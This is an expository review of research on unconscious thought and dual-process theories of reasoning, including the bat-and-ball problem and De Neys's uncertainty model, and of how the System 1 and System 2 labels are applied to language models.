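
### Medical decisions

Some researchers have advised clinicians to use unconscious thought for difficult cases. A 2010 experiment supported the idea when clinical psychology students made more accurate diagnoses after four minutes of word puzzles than after four minutes of thought. *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (Vadillo, Kostopoulou and Shanks, 2015) combined that experiment with three later studies of medical students and physicians. Shanks, a psychologist, had criticized the original *Science* article in a letter.

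The average effect was 0.14, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.43. That is not a good reason to recommend distraction to doctors, but the interval includes both zero and the supporters' figure of 0.218. Vadillo and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors for most of the separate comparisons. Most favored no effect, but three substantially supported distraction and one substantially supported deliberation. The funnel plot was symmetrical, so selective publication does not seem to have distorted this smaller literature.

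In the medical studies, experienced clinicians tended to do worse after distraction (−0.14) and novices better (0.24). The difference between the two groups was significant, although neither average was clearly different from zero. Dijksterhuis and colleagues had instead argued in 2009, from a study of people predicting soccer results, that experts gain the most from unconscious thought.

### Why distraction and deliberation come out alike

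The most plausible explanation, which is close to the one in Shanks's letter, is that people in every group have mostly made up their minds by the time they finish reading. They adjust their opinion of the Hatsdun as they read each fact, raising it a little for good mileage and lowering it a little for poor legroom. After twelve facts they have an opinion of the car without having to remember the facts. Psychologists call this an on-line judgment, as opposed to one that people work out later from memory. If people do the task this way, the deliberators spend their time finding reasons to keep an opinion they already have.

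Several findings fit this account:

- **People stop thinking quickly.** In the experiment with 399 students, those who could stop when they liked took 23 seconds on average. Those who had to continue for three minutes said that they had needed 37 seconds. In one of the medical studies, physicians who could think for as long as they wanted took a median of 7 seconds.
- **More thought did not improve the choice.** Among the students who set their own pace, those who chose correctly took 22 seconds and those who chose wrongly took 25, a difference well within chance.
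- **Distracted people have an answer ready.** In the first 2012 experiment, they needed only about nine seconds to choose once the puzzle was over.
- **Immediate choosers do about as well as anyone else**, as both Acker and Calvillo and Penaloza found.

The evidence on order is less clear. People who update their opinions as they read might give extra weight to the latest facts, and Newell and colleagues reported such an effect in 2009. Calvillo and Penaloza found no sign that people favored the car they had read about last. The best car won 17 of 20 votes when it came first, 12 when it came second, 19 when it came third and 15 when it came last. But Calvillo and Penaloza's design could not show whether later facts about a car counted for more than earlier facts about the same car.

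On-line judgment explains why the two conditions usually produce similar results, but not why the deliberators in the original experiments did so badly. They may have done badly because they had to keep thinking for minutes. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn found some support for this when they compared two of their experiments. Deliberators who had to think for three minutes chose correctly 54% of the time, compared with 84% for those who set their own pace. Distracted students did about equally well in both experiments.

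But this comparison was between 24 people in one experiment and 32 in another, and the researchers thought of it only after seeing the results. The 2015 experiment tested the idea properly by randomly assigning students to think for a fixed three minutes or at their own pace. The fixed-time group was correct 59.4% of the time and the self-paced group 56.9% (p = .61), so forced deliberation did no harm. Luck and selective reporting are therefore simpler explanations for the low scores in the early experiments, although some unknown feature of those sessions may also have contributed.

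Another problem with long deliberation periods is that deliberators can spend much of the time distracted too. In the first 2012 experiment, 32 of the 48 students said that once they had decided, they spent the rest of the three minutes thinking about unrelated things.

### The defenders' case

Dijksterhuis conceded in Scientific American's *Unconscious Thought Not So Smart after All* that earlier research had sometimes used "suboptimal analyses", but he rejected the 2015 meta-analysis. He believed it would have reached a different conclusion if it had included all the earlier experiments.

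For choices between products, the objection is weak. The researchers left out 12 experiments of this type. In seven, people were told to memorize the facts instead of forming an impression, four used simple choices, and one lacked enough reported data. The theory predicts no advantage for distraction in simple choices, and the supporters' own meta-analysis had found none when people were not trying to evaluate the options. According to Scientific American, only one of the excluded experiments had been presented as showing an advantage for distraction.

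The objection is stronger for other kinds of judgment. The meta-analysis also left out 48 comparisons on subjects such as creativity, satisfaction with a purchase, lie detection and legal guilt. In the 2012 count, all seven experiments on fairness, guilt and moral dilemmas favored distraction. Ham was the lead author of every article that reported them, so the results need a large test by other researchers. Still, the failure to replicate the effect with cars and apartments does not show that distraction is useless for deciding whether an employer treated a job applicant fairly.

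Supporters also argue that the effect is sensitive to small changes in procedure, which would explain why so many laboratories missed it. The 2015 experiment addressed this directly by using the conditions they had named. Supporters can always propose further conditions, but each one makes the effect less useful. If distraction helps only with a particular kind of puzzle and a particular number of seconds per fact, people can't rely on it for everyday decisions such as buying a sofa.

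Brian Nosek, a psychologist who helped launch a large project to repeat published experiments, was more optimistic. He said in the news story that he expected the theory to survive because it agreed with other theories of the time. The idea that the mind works on problems outside awareness could survive the loss of this one effect. But the reported improvement in choices after distraction was the main reason for believing that unconscious thought is better than conscious thought on complex problems.

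Another defense is that deliberation has not produced consistently better decisions either. Vadillo and colleagues acknowledge this, citing John Bargh's 2011 article *Unconscious thought theory and its discontents*. Acker's average advantage for deliberation over an immediate choice was close to zero, and in the experiment with 399 students, deliberation did slightly worse than distraction. The replications show no reliable advantage for either distraction or deliberation in this task.

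The replications don't show that people choose equally well whether or not they think. If people form their opinions while reading, all the groups have already thought about the cars, and the experiment compares only what they do afterwards. The deliberators also had to work from memory, with no method to follow. Letting them see the facts again may not change the outcome. Newell and colleagues included a group who could see the facts while deliberating, and Acker judged that counting this group would have made little difference to the overall result.

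Deliberation may help more when it follows a set procedure, as it did in a 2010 study by Mamede and colleagues that was included in the medical meta-analysis. On complex cases, experienced physicians made significantly better diagnoses after deliberating this way than after distraction, while medical students did about equally well either way.

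## The dispute over two types of thinking

Psychologists who study reasoning mostly use problems that contain a trap, unlike the choice between the Hatsdun and the other cars. In the best-known problem, someone pays $1.10 in total for a bat and a ball. The bat's price is $1 higher than the ball's, and the task is to work out the price of the ball. The correct answer is 5 cents. The answer that springs to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

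In the popular version of dual-process theory, fast thinking produces the answer of 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem, and slow thinking, if it occurs, corrects it to 5 cents. Critics have disputed nearly every part of this account, and the theory's supporters have abandoned some of it.

### The theory in its careful form

Evans and Stanovich (2013) replied to the critics in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* with a more careful version of their theory. By then both avoided the terms System 1 and System 2, because "System 1" sounds like a single thing in the brain, and wrote of Type 1 and Type 2 instead. Type 1 covers a mix of processes, including emotional reactions and skills practiced until they become automatic.

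These processes are all autonomous, meaning that they start when the right trigger appears, whether or not the person wants them to. They also make little demand on working memory, the small mental store in which people hold information while they use it. Type 2 thinking needs working memory and involves cognitive decoupling, which means keeping a supposition separate from what one believes. To check the answer "10 cents", for example, a person has to suppose that it is right, work out that the total would then be $1.20, and drop the supposition.

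| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defining features | Autonomous; does not need working memory | Needs working memory; can reason from suppositions |
| Features that often go with them | Fast, unconscious, high capacity, associative, unrelated to cognitive ability, biased | Slow, conscious, limited capacity, rule-based, better in people of higher ability, correct |

Evans and Stanovich treat the features in the last row as tendencies. People can apply a rule hastily, and Type 1 thinking often gives the right answer. It does well in "benign" environments, where people have had practice with useful cues, but badly in "hostile" ones, where familiar cues mislead or others arrange them for their own advantage, as supermarkets do when they lay out their floor space.

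Their account of how the two types interact is "default-interventionist". Type 1 processes quickly supply a default answer, which people give unless Type 2 thinking intervenes. To correct it, they have to hold back "10 cents" and work out a better answer. Whether they try depends partly on how right the first answer feels. People who are confident in it spend less time rethinking, even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy. It also depends on how inclined they are to question their first thoughts. So one person may answer 10 cents because they never doubted it, and another because they doubted it but couldn't do the algebra.

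Some other dual-process theorists think both types start at the same time and run in parallel. Evans and Stanovich object that fast thinking would then have to wait for slow thinking before a person could settle any disagreement between them. Constant deliberation would also use working memory that people need for other things.

### Vague definitions and single-process alternatives

Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued in 2009 that two-system theories were conceptually unclear and rested on questionable methods and too little evidence. Evans and Stanovich accept much of the criticism about clarity. Psychologists had described the two types as implicit and explicit, associative and rule-based, or impulsive and reflective, among other pairs, and by 2004 Stanovich could list 23 such theories. These pairs of terms don't mean the same thing, so evidence for one theory may not support another.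 Evans and Stanovich reply that critics should address a particular theory with a stated definition. This is reasonable, but it means their defense doesn't cover everyone who uses the labels.

Other critics doubt that there are two kinds of process at all. Magda Osman argued in 2004 that a single system could explain the evidence. In 2011 Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer proposed that intuitive and deliberate judgments both work by applying rules. One of their examples was belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable.

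In experiments that Evans and two colleagues published in 1983, people judged whether a conclusion had to follow from two premises. In one argument, the premises were that nothing addictive is cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap, and the conclusion was that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The argument is invalid because every addictive thing might be an expensive cigarette, but 71% of people accepted the conclusion, which is true. Only 10% accepted an invalid argument with an unbelievable conclusion. For valid arguments, 89% accepted a believable conclusion and 56% an unbelievable one.

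Dual-process theorists explain these figures by two competing processes, whereas Kruglanski and Gigerenzer see a conflict between two rules. Evans and Stanovich concede that the percentages show only that there are two sources of influence. They rely instead on experiments in which people were short of time or had to remember something else. Under this pressure, logic influenced answers less and belief influenced them more. If the pressure had simply made the task harder, people would be expected to guess more, which would have weakened both influences.

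A single-process theorist can answer that people under pressure fall back on an easier rule. Evans and Stanovich find this implausible for two main reasons. Brain scans show different areas active when people follow logic than when they follow belief. And most people can explain a correct answer, but nobody seems to report relying on belief bias.

The argument from explanations does not apply well to the bat-and-ball problem. Meyer and Frederick (2023), in *The formation and revision of intuitions*, point out that people often know they arrived at 10 cents by subtracting $1 from $1.10.

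Computer models suggest that answers and response times may not settle whether there are two types of thinking. Purcell (2025) built six models in which possible answers race each other, and compared them with data from two-response experiments, in which people answer twice. The models ranged from one with a single process to ones in which confidence controls further thinking. All six reproduced the main patterns, so the data fit two-process theories but also fit others.

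### Features that do not occur together

In *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), David Melnikoff and John Bargh criticized the lists of features. They considered whether a process is conscious, intentional, controllable and efficient, meaning that it takes little mental effort. These four features can combine in 16 ways, but the usual typology recognizes only two. Type 1 processes are efficient but not conscious, intentional or controllable, and Type 2 processes are the reverse. Typing fits neither description, because a good typist types a word on purpose and can stop at any time, but hardly notices the separate keystrokes.

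Melnikoff and Bargh argued that nobody had shown these features to be correlated, that there were good reasons to think they were not, and that the features were incoherent. They concluded that psychologists should stop dividing thinking into two types.

Pennycook and four co-authors (2018), including De Neys, Evans and Stanovich, replied that the critique targeted a view they had already rejected. They argued that a dual-process theory needs only one feature that separates the two types of thinking, and that the other features need not correlate with it.

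In a rejoinder, *The Insidious Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh objected that a defining feature yields no predictions if no other features accompany it. They also quoted recent passages in which the same theorists still listed the features together. For example, a 2017 article by De Neys and a colleague described Type 1 processing as fast, autonomous, unconscious and independent of working memory.

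The rejoinder is right that a definition alone predicts nothing. Suppose a theorist defines Type 2 thinking as thinking that needs working memory. To predict that a memory task will make people worse at the bat-and-ball problem, the theorist must add that people usually need working memory to reach the correct answer, 5 cents. But an experiment can test that single claim, which doesn't require speed, awareness and intention to vary with the use of working memory as well. The critique is more damaging to researchers' common shortcut of concluding that an answer was unconscious or effortless because it was fast.

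### Correct answers that come first

The claim that people usually need working memory to reach 5 cents is also disputed. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) criticizes what he calls the exclusivity assumption, that some responses can come only from deliberation. If this were true of the bat-and-ball problem, anyone who answered 5 cents would have had to deliberate.

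De Neys finds the same assumption in theories of moral judgment, which hold that people must deliberate before they accept one death to prevent five. It also appears in theories of cooperation, though researchers disagree about whether sharing or selfishness requires deliberation.

Early evidence seemed to support exclusivity. People who gave the supposedly deliberate answers took longer and scored higher on tests of cognitive ability. Such answers were also rarer when people were under time pressure or had to do a memory task at the same time. Later studies found smaller effects or none. In a large study of reasoning biases by Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), such constraints lowered accuracy from 62% to 52%. If correct answers depended on deliberation, and the constraints prevented most of it, accuracy should have fallen much further.

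Two-response experiments provide more direct evidence. Bago and De Neys ran seven such studies with the bat-and-ball problem for *The Smart System 1* (2019). People who were right after reflection had often been right in their first, hurried answer. De Neys reports the same pattern for other reasoning problems, moral dilemmas and decisions about sharing money. Deliberation sometimes corrects a wrong answer, but he considers this the exception.

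This finding is about how people reach correct answers. It doesn't mean that people in general should trust their first answer to the bat-and-ball problem. If 25 out of 100 people end up with the correct answer and 15 of those 25 gave it the first time, most correct answers needed no correction, even though the great majority of first answers were wrong.

People who give the wrong answer also seem to sense that it may be wrong. In one task, they win by drawing a red marble from either a small tray with 1 red marble out of 10 or a large tray with 9 out of 100. The small tray offers better odds, 10% against 9%, but many choose the large one because it holds more red marbles. Those who do tend to be slower and less confident than when the large tray holds 11 red marbles and is the better choice. This happens even under time pressure or a memory load, though a few studies have failed to find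 it.

Beucler (2025), in *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow*, extended the two-response method to a verbal trick question: how many of each animal did Moses bring onto the Ark? People usually say "two", although the ark was Noah's. Some noticed the error without deliberating, and those who missed it were less confident than usual, even when they had little chance to deliberate. Initial accuracy tended to depend on how closely the wrong name was related in meaning to the right one.

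One objection is that people may deliberate a little even in a hurry. De Neys replies that earlier researchers used the same techniques to argue for exclusivity, and that stricter deadlines and heavier loads usually don't change the results. This shifts the burden of proof, but he admits that no experiment can rule out very quick deliberation.

Handley, Ghasemi and Bialek (2023) raise a different problem in *Illusory intuitions*. People may reach the logical answer through a superficial shortcut that happens to agree with logic on the experiment's problems. For example, someone who has seen the bat-and-ball problem before might say 5 cents from memory, and would get it wrong if the prices changed. Handley and colleagues conclude that intuition cannot routinely produce the answers that people credit to deliberation.

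De Neys agrees that people can reach the same answer in different ways. When he and Bago asked people to justify their answers, those who were right at first often struggled to say why, while those who were right after deliberation usually could. So deliberation may help people explain an answer, even if they often don't need it to find one.

Meyer and Frederick also doubt that most correct answers are intuitive. In 59 studies with 72,310 participants, they found that people often keep the wrong intuition after reflecting, even when they see simple arithmetic that contradicts it. The forum post *A Bat and Ball made me Sad* reproduces one of their questions, about a bat and ball that cost $110 together. The question included the answer, $5, and an instruction to enter the number 5, but 23% of people still failed to give the correct answer. Some of them may not have read that part, but the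 result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people only need to slow down.

In *A good architecture for fast and slow thinking*, Stanovich and Toplak (2023) deny that any recent theory of reasoning relied heavily on the exclusivity assumption, though they accept that older work overstated how often people override their intuitions. De Neys replies that Stanovich dropped the assumption in 2018 and Evans in 2019, and that he disagrees with Stanovich and Toplak only about the timing.

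The 2013 article offers some support to both. Evans and Stanovich wrote that on many classic problems, people need cognitive capacity to hold back the intuitive answer and come up with the better one. But they predicted exceptions when Type 1 processing leads to success.

### What triggers deliberation

Exclusivity also makes it hard to explain how deliberation begins. Most dual-process theorists think that people deliberate only when they need to, so people must have some way of recognizing that need. The traditional explanation is that they notice a conflict between their intuition and the result of deliberation. A person would then start checking "10 cents" because it conflicts with "5 cents". But if only deliberation can produce "5 cents", the person must already have deliberated to notice the conflict.

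De Neys considers several ways out and rejects them:

- A little easy deliberation might detect the conflict. But if easy deliberation can find the 5 cents, the answer does not require hard deliberation after all.
- A third system might compare the two answers. It would still have to wait for deliberation to produce one of them.
- Deliberation might run all the time. People would then waste effort on easy questions, and they could not answer quickly and still check for conflict.
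- People might never start deliberating by themselves. This is consistent, but it cannot explain those who solve such problems without being told to think again.

His own solution is that both answers can arise as intuitions. Through years of schooling, people practice arithmetic until some of it becomes automatic, so the problem may bring both "10 cents" and "5 cents" to mind, with different strengths. If I₁ and I₂ are the strengths of the two intuitions, on a scale from 0 to 1, the person's uncertainty is

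U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|.

People start deliberating when uncertainty (U) rises above a threshold and stop when it falls back below. Suppose the threshold is 0.7. Someone whose intuition for "10 cents" has a strength of 0.9 and for "5 cents" 0.2 has a U of 0.3, and answers 10 cents without deliberating. Someone with strengths of 0.7 and 0.6 has a U of 0.9 and starts to deliberate. If checking the sum lowers "10 cents" to 0.1 and raises "5 cents" to 0.8, U drops to 0.3 and the person stops. A third person, with "5 cents" at 0.9 and "10 cents" at 0.1, gives the right answer at once.

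The model accounts for correct first answers and for people who feel some doubt about a wrong answer but give it anyway. De Neys presents it as a sketch and acknowledges that there is little direct evidence that practice produces the correct intuitions. He does cite promising experiments in which a short training led most people to solve bat-and-ball problems correctly in their first answer, with benefits that lasted at least two months.

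The formula assigns two faint intuitions, at 0.1, as much uncertainty as two strong ones, at 0.9, although a faint conflict hardly seems worth deliberating about. De Neys suggests that multiplying U by both strengths might fix this. But then uncertainty would be zero whenever a problem brought only one intuition to mind, or none, so nobody would deliberate about a completely new problem. His original formula gives such a problem the maximum uncertainty, which makes more sense.

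Rakefet Ackerman and Kinga Morsanyi object, in a commentary on De Neys's model, that it would require a person whose uncertainty stayed high to deliberate forever. In the model they prefer, people become willing to answer with less confidence as time passes, and may give up and say they don't know. De Neys agrees that his model needs a better account of stopping, and thinks theirs might supply one.

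He also argues that a single-process theory would face the same puzzle, because it too has to explain why people put more effort into some problems than others. Another commentator, George Ainslie, thinks reward is enough to explain this, since people learn which shortcuts are rewarded. He adds that both shortcuts and deliberation come in all speeds, with no obvious boundary between the two types of thinking.

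### What trick questions can show

Even if intuition can produce both answers, researchers might still be able to say which one people tend to select without deliberating. In *Categorizing Judgments as Likely to be Selected by Intuition or Deliberation*, Dewey defends this weaker form of exclusivity by separating generating a response from selecting it. Both 5 and 10 cents might come to mind intuitively, but people might select 10 cents mostly by intuition and 5 cents mostly by deliberation, which De Neys's model allows.

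Dewey wants to keep some version of the assumption because researchers need a way to sort responses before they can compare intuition with deliberation. Researchers who use brain imaging to study moral intuition, for instance, must first decide which judgments were intuitive. She recommends describing a response only as more or less likely to be intuitive, and checking that classification separately. The check matters because the two-response results show that counting every "5 cents" answer as a product of deliberation would misclassify many of them.

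In *Conflict paradigms cannot reveal competence*, Feiman questions the method of tempting people with a wrong answer. He compares it to studying how people walk by chaining weights to their ankles. An experimenter who saw them stumble might conclude that walking takes great effort and talent, when the weights caused the stumbling.

Feiman takes a historical example from the work of the psychologist Jean Piaget, who showed children two equal rows of coins and then spread one row out. Children as old as six said the rows no longer had the same number, and Piaget concluded that they could not reason about number itself. Later researchers did not need a full explanation of why children failed this task. They removed the misleading cue and found that much younger children understood a good deal about number.

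By the same reasoning, the bat-and-ball problem shows how a tempting answer interferes with arithmetic, but it shows much less about how well people do arithmetic or how they learned it. Someone who says 10 cents may have no trouble with an equation such as 2x + 1 = 1.10. Feiman therefore thinks such tasks do not justify De Neys's conclusion that correct intuitions develop through practice. The training experiments partly answer this objection by showing that practice can produce correct first answers, but they do not show that people who were right without training had learned in the same way.

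### How unconscious thought theory fits in

Dual-process theorists divide thinking into quick intuition and slow deliberation. Unconscious thought theory also has two types, but Dijksterhuis and Nordgren distinguish them by whether the thought involves conscious attention, and both types are slow.

Unconscious thought would fit poorly into either column of Evans and Stanovich's table. Like Type 1 processing, it would leave working memory free, since people supposedly weigh up apartments while busy with a two-back task. But Type 1 processes run whenever their trigger appears, without direction from a person's wider goals, whereas unconscious thought supposedly happens only when people expect to make a decision. It would also be slow, taking minutes or even days.

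Standard dual-process theories don't need such a process. In the default-interventionist version, people get a quick first answer, and any improvement they make by thinking comes from Type 2 reasoning. That account doesn't imply that people choose better cars after a word search. Large replications found no such advantage, which contradicted unconscious thought theory but not dual-process theory. If distraction had reliably helped, dual-process theorists might have had to broaden the definition of Type 1 or add a third type.

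Deliberation gave no reliable advantage in those experiments either. This result is compatible with dual-process theory as Evans and Stanovich describe it, because they reject the idea that deliberation always improves decisions. They expect it to help mainly when someone's first answer is misleading and they have the means to correct it. In the car task, people usually formed reasonable impressions as they read, and there was no equation to solve.

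The experiments are easy to confuse because they use similar tasks, such as remembering a pattern of dots or doing a two-back task, to keep working memory busy. Dual-process researchers expect this to hurt people's answers to the bat-and-ball problem, while Dijksterhuis expected it to improve their choice of apartment. These predictions are compatible because, under unconscious thought theory, problems with exact rules require conscious thought.

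Unconscious thought would have been a good example for Melnikoff and Bargh, since it was supposed to serve a goal without being conscious. Their argument doesn't depend on this example, because it concerns whether features such as being conscious and serving a goal go together in general.

Correct first answers don't support unconscious thought theory. People in two-response experiments give their first answer within seconds of reading the problem, while a memory task interferes with their thinking, so they have no interval in which to think unconsciously. De Neys attributes their success to earlier practice, which makes it much more like a chess master's recognition of a position than a preference that forms while someone solves anagrams.

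## How System 1 and System 2 are applied to language models

AI researchers adopted the terms System 1 and System 2 while psychologists were still arguing over whether people have two types of thinking. Some researchers use the terms only as labels for answering without written reasoning and answering with it. Others use them as a design for software with a fast part and a slow part. A third group claims that language models think in the same two ways as people. Evidence against this third claim doesn't count against the other two uses.

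### Three uses of the labels

*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) uses the labels as shorthand. It proposes "System 2 Thinking" as an umbrella term for test-time compute and reasoning, and notes that the field already uses "learning" in a similarly loose way. It adds that human System 2 thinking is much deeper and more complex than the paper's own methods. *Agentic Large Language Models* also uses the labels, but describes language models as "not even close to being human". It explains the benefit of written steps without psychology, saying that they make the correct answer more probable.

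*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested models on 200 variants of the bat-and-ball problem at successive stages of training, counting 10 cents as System 1 thinking and 5 cents as System 2 thinking. OLMo3-32B switched back and forth between the two answers from stage to stage, while a smaller version mostly stayed with 10 cents. These results show which answer each model preferred, but calling 5 cents "System 2" adds the exclusivity assumption that only System 2 produces the correct answer. That assumption is doubtful because people's first answers are sometimes correct. *Giving AI Personalities Leads to More Human-Like Reasoning* (2025) criticizes the related assumption that System 1 leads to wrong answers.

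In *DualSpec*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) used the labels to design a way to try to speed up research agents, which are programs in which a language model answers a question by repeatedly searching the web and opening pages. The models they tested wrote 1.65 to 2.95 times as much reasoning before a search as before opening a page, so the researchers called searching System 2 and opening pages System 1. They let a small model with reasoning draft the searches and a large model without reasoning choose the pages.

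With a model called MiroThinker, the large model answered 63.1% of questions on a standard test correctly when it used full reasoning. Accuracy stayed the same when the small model handled the searches, and was 64.1% when the large model chose pages without reasoning. Swapping the roles lowered accuracy to about 57%, a drop of six or seven answers if the test had 103 questions, as the percentages suggest. The complete system ran up to 3.28 times as fast at similar accuracy. These results hold whether or not people search and select in the same way.

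*DynamicMind* (2025) states that language models "mimic human cognitive systems", with fast answers matching System 1 and chains of thought matching System 2. Its software has fast, normal and slow modes, but the two-system theory has no obvious place for the normal one. *From System 1 to System 2* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, describes o1 and R1 as designed to emulate System 2. That may describe the developers' aim accurately, but it doesn't establish whether the models work like human deliberation.

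### How the features compare

An ordinary reasoning model uses the same network for short and long answers, and it generates both reasoning tokens and answer tokens through forward passes. It has no second component that researchers could call System 2, though its long answers might still share the features that psychologists associate with slow thinking.

Speed fits the distinction fairly well, since a model takes longer to answer if it writes a thousand tokens first. But speed also depends on the size of the model. If a small model writes 100 tokens per second and a large one writes 20, the small model can finish 200 tokens of reasoning and a 20-token answer in 2.2 seconds, while the large model needs 3 seconds for a 60-token answer with no reasoning. What counts as fast also depends on the comparison. Roitman considers all ordinary language models slow because they typically take between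 half a second and five seconds, compared with 10 to 70 milliseconds for models that return only a decision.

Effort is harder to compare between people and language models. People find deliberation tiring and often avoid it. A model needs more computation to reason more, which uses electricity and costs money, but it doesn't get tired.

Extra computation can also improve a model's answers without anything that resembles deliberation. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) inserted meaningless characters, such as spaces or periods, just before a model had to answer. This gives the model more positions at which to compute, but no written steps. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose by up to 12.4 percentage points in the smallest model (1.7 billion parameters). Larger models gained less, and with more than 1,024 added characters nearly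 all of them fell to the 20% range, about what guessing would achieve.

Working memory matters most for the comparison, because Evans and Stanovich define Type 2 thinking as thinking that requires it. The closest equivalent in a model is the text so far, where a chain of thought stores intermediate results. But a model must also use this text to answer immediately, so requiring it doesn't distinguish immediate answers from reasoned ones. Capacity also differs greatly, since people can hold only a few items in working memory, while Llama 3.1 8B, one of the small models that Jang and colleagues tested, accepts about 131,000 tokens.

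People can usually describe the steps of their deliberate thinking but not how an intuition arose. Similarly, researchers can often read a model's chain of thought but can't directly read the computation in its layers. The similarity is limited because people are describing their own thinking, while researchers are reading a model's output from the outside. Readable steps don't show that a model is aware of anything, and they may not accurately explain its answer. People's explanations can also be inaccurate. Roitman describes early work by Peter Wason and Evans in which superficial features of the problem caused people's choices, but people gave logical-sounding reasons for them.

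Autonomy, a defining feature of Type 1 processes, also fails to distinguish quick answers from reasoned ones. A forward pass runs whenever the software calls for one, so the passes that produce a long chain of thought are as autonomous as those that produce a one-word reply. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) instead contrasts models with people. Reasoning models now deliberate without being told to, but only in response to a query. They compute nothing between queries, whereas a person's brain remains active between tasks.

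People and language models also differ in what triggers slow thinking. In De Neys's model, people begin to deliberate when their own intuitions leave them uncertain. For a language model, a developer may choose the effort level. *DynamicMind* uses a small trained program, the "Mind Router", to pick a mode for each question, so the decision comes from outside the model that answers. Reasoning models that skip written reasoning on prompts that look easy are closer to people, but a model could learn to do this from the wording of questions, without first producing an answer and detecting uncertainty about it.

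### The case for the labels

The lack of a second network does not necessarily rule out a System 2 in language models, because people may not have a separate System 2 either. Some theorists hold that System 2 consists of repeated cycles of System 1 activity. In their view, people deliberate by breaking a hard problem into parts they can solve intuitively, and use words, written figures or mental images to keep track of the results.

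Slow reasoning can be made up of quick steps, as when someone multiplies 13 by 14. Few people know the answer at once, but "ten fourteens" brings 140 to mind and "three fourteens" brings 42, and adding them gives 182. The whole process is slow because it takes several steps, and it uses working memory because the person has to remember 140 while working out 42. A chain of thought is similar, since each forward pass contributes a small step and the text stores the results. This is the best argument for applying the System 1 and System 2 labels to language models, because it means that people and models are alike in using the same network for both quick steps and slow reasoning.

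*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, by Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and twelve co-authors, models a person as a network that continues patterns, much as a language model continues text. The theory has no separate System 2. It treats deliberation as just a long chain of thought, a habit that people learn and use when several continuations compete.

The theory measures this competition by entropy, which is high when probability is spread over many possible continuations:

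H = −Σ p log₂ p.

If "10 cents" has a probability of 0.9 and "5 cents" has 0.1, the entropy is about 0.47 bits. If both have 0.5, it is 1 bit. Leibo and colleagues suggest that people experience high entropy as the sense of conflict that De Neys describes. Entropy also distinguishes a conflict between two strong intuitions from one between two weak ones, which De Neys's formula treats alike. Ten answers with a probability of 0.1 each have an entropy of 3.3 bits, so a problem that brings no definite answer to mind would need the most thought.

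The theory also explains why remembering digits disrupts deliberation. The digits repeatedly take up the mental workspace where the next step would appear. People can still give practiced answers while remembering digits because those answers require few steps, and enough repetition can turn a whole chain of steps into an immediate response.

It also explains how thinking longer can make people more biased, which complicates the view that System 2 corrects errors. In experiments by Dan Kahan and colleagues, people used a table of figures to judge whether a gun ban had reduced crime. People who noticed that the right calculation contradicted their politics could use their next few steps to find fault with it, and being good with numbers could make that easier.

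But this theory of people starts by assuming that their minds work like language models, so it can't be independent evidence that they do. Leibo and colleagues defend their approach as simpler than its rivals, mainly theories in which people maximize rewards. The theory also only partly supports the System 1 and System 2 labels. If it is right, people and models are alike because both have a single process that can run for a shorter or longer time, and "two systems" is a misleading description of either.

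Comparing language models to System 1 and System 2 has led to useful experiments. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes one in which Michal Kosinski, Thilo Hagendorff and Sarah Fabi gave reasoning tasks to ten generations of OpenAI models and found that the models could work through problems in steps and do better than people on basic tests. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) cites evidence that earlier models made the intuitive errors typical of people, but that models' errors don't always match human ones.

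### Does a separate slow network help?

In *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs*, Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether giving slow thinking its own network makes two networks reason better than one with the same resources. They used two small models, GPT-2 and a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3. They were partly inspired by evidence that people use partly different brain areas for deliberate control and for habits.

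In one design, a first network produces the text, and a second network reads the first one's internal state. The second network sends back a fixed number of vectors (lists of numbers) to help the first predict the next words. It was meant to deliberate in these vectors instead of in written steps. Training both networks together gave the best results.

For comparison, they gave a single network the same number of extra vectors, which it learned during training. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The general score averages five standard tests, GSM8K consists of school math problems, and ProsQA tests logical reasoning.

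| Test | Model | One network | Two networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | GPT-2 | 48.1 | 48.5 |
| General | Qwen-3 | 40.7 | 49.4 |
| GSM8K | GPT-2 | 26.5 | 31.5 |
| GSM8K | Qwen-3 | 38.5 | 38.6 |
| ProsQA | GPT-2 | 97.7 | 99.0 |
| ProsQA | Qwen-3 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

With Qwen-3, the two networks had no real advantage on the reasoning tests, where a slow system should help most. Their clearest lead, 8.7 points on Qwen-3's general tests, is hard to interpret because further training had itself lowered Qwen-3's scores. With GPT-2, they led by 5 points on school math. But the two-network system had about twice as many trainable weights, and Coda-Forno and colleagues report that a single network with the same total number did better.

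The researchers also checked whether the vectors had different functions. After general training, about 99% of the variation in one vector typically lay in directions that another vector already used, so the vectors were largely redundant. When the researchers added a penalty for this overlap, accuracy on a puzzle that involves combining numbers to reach a target rose from 51.1% to 62.6%, but the model got worse at predicting ordinary text. Adding a second network as System 2 was not enough by itself, but they conclude that the dual-system idea may still work if training forces the parts to specialize.

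### Looking for two modes inside one model

A single network could still have two modes of operation. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a way to look for them. Researchers give a model pairs of openings, one from a fast response and one from a slow one, and record its internal states. They find the direction along which the states in each pair differ most. They aim to control how the model reasons by pushing its states along that direction.

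Fast and slow openings are also worded differently, so the direction might reflect style or format. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports that a model's internal states differed between three supposed modes of reasoning, but that the differences reflected the format of the tasks. When researchers classified the model's written reasoning, the classification matched the intended mode only 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. Pushing the states toward a particular mode had about the same effect as pushing them in a random direction. The three modes were apparently not fast and slow thinking, so the result is a reason for caution about the method but doesn't refute the work on thinking speed.

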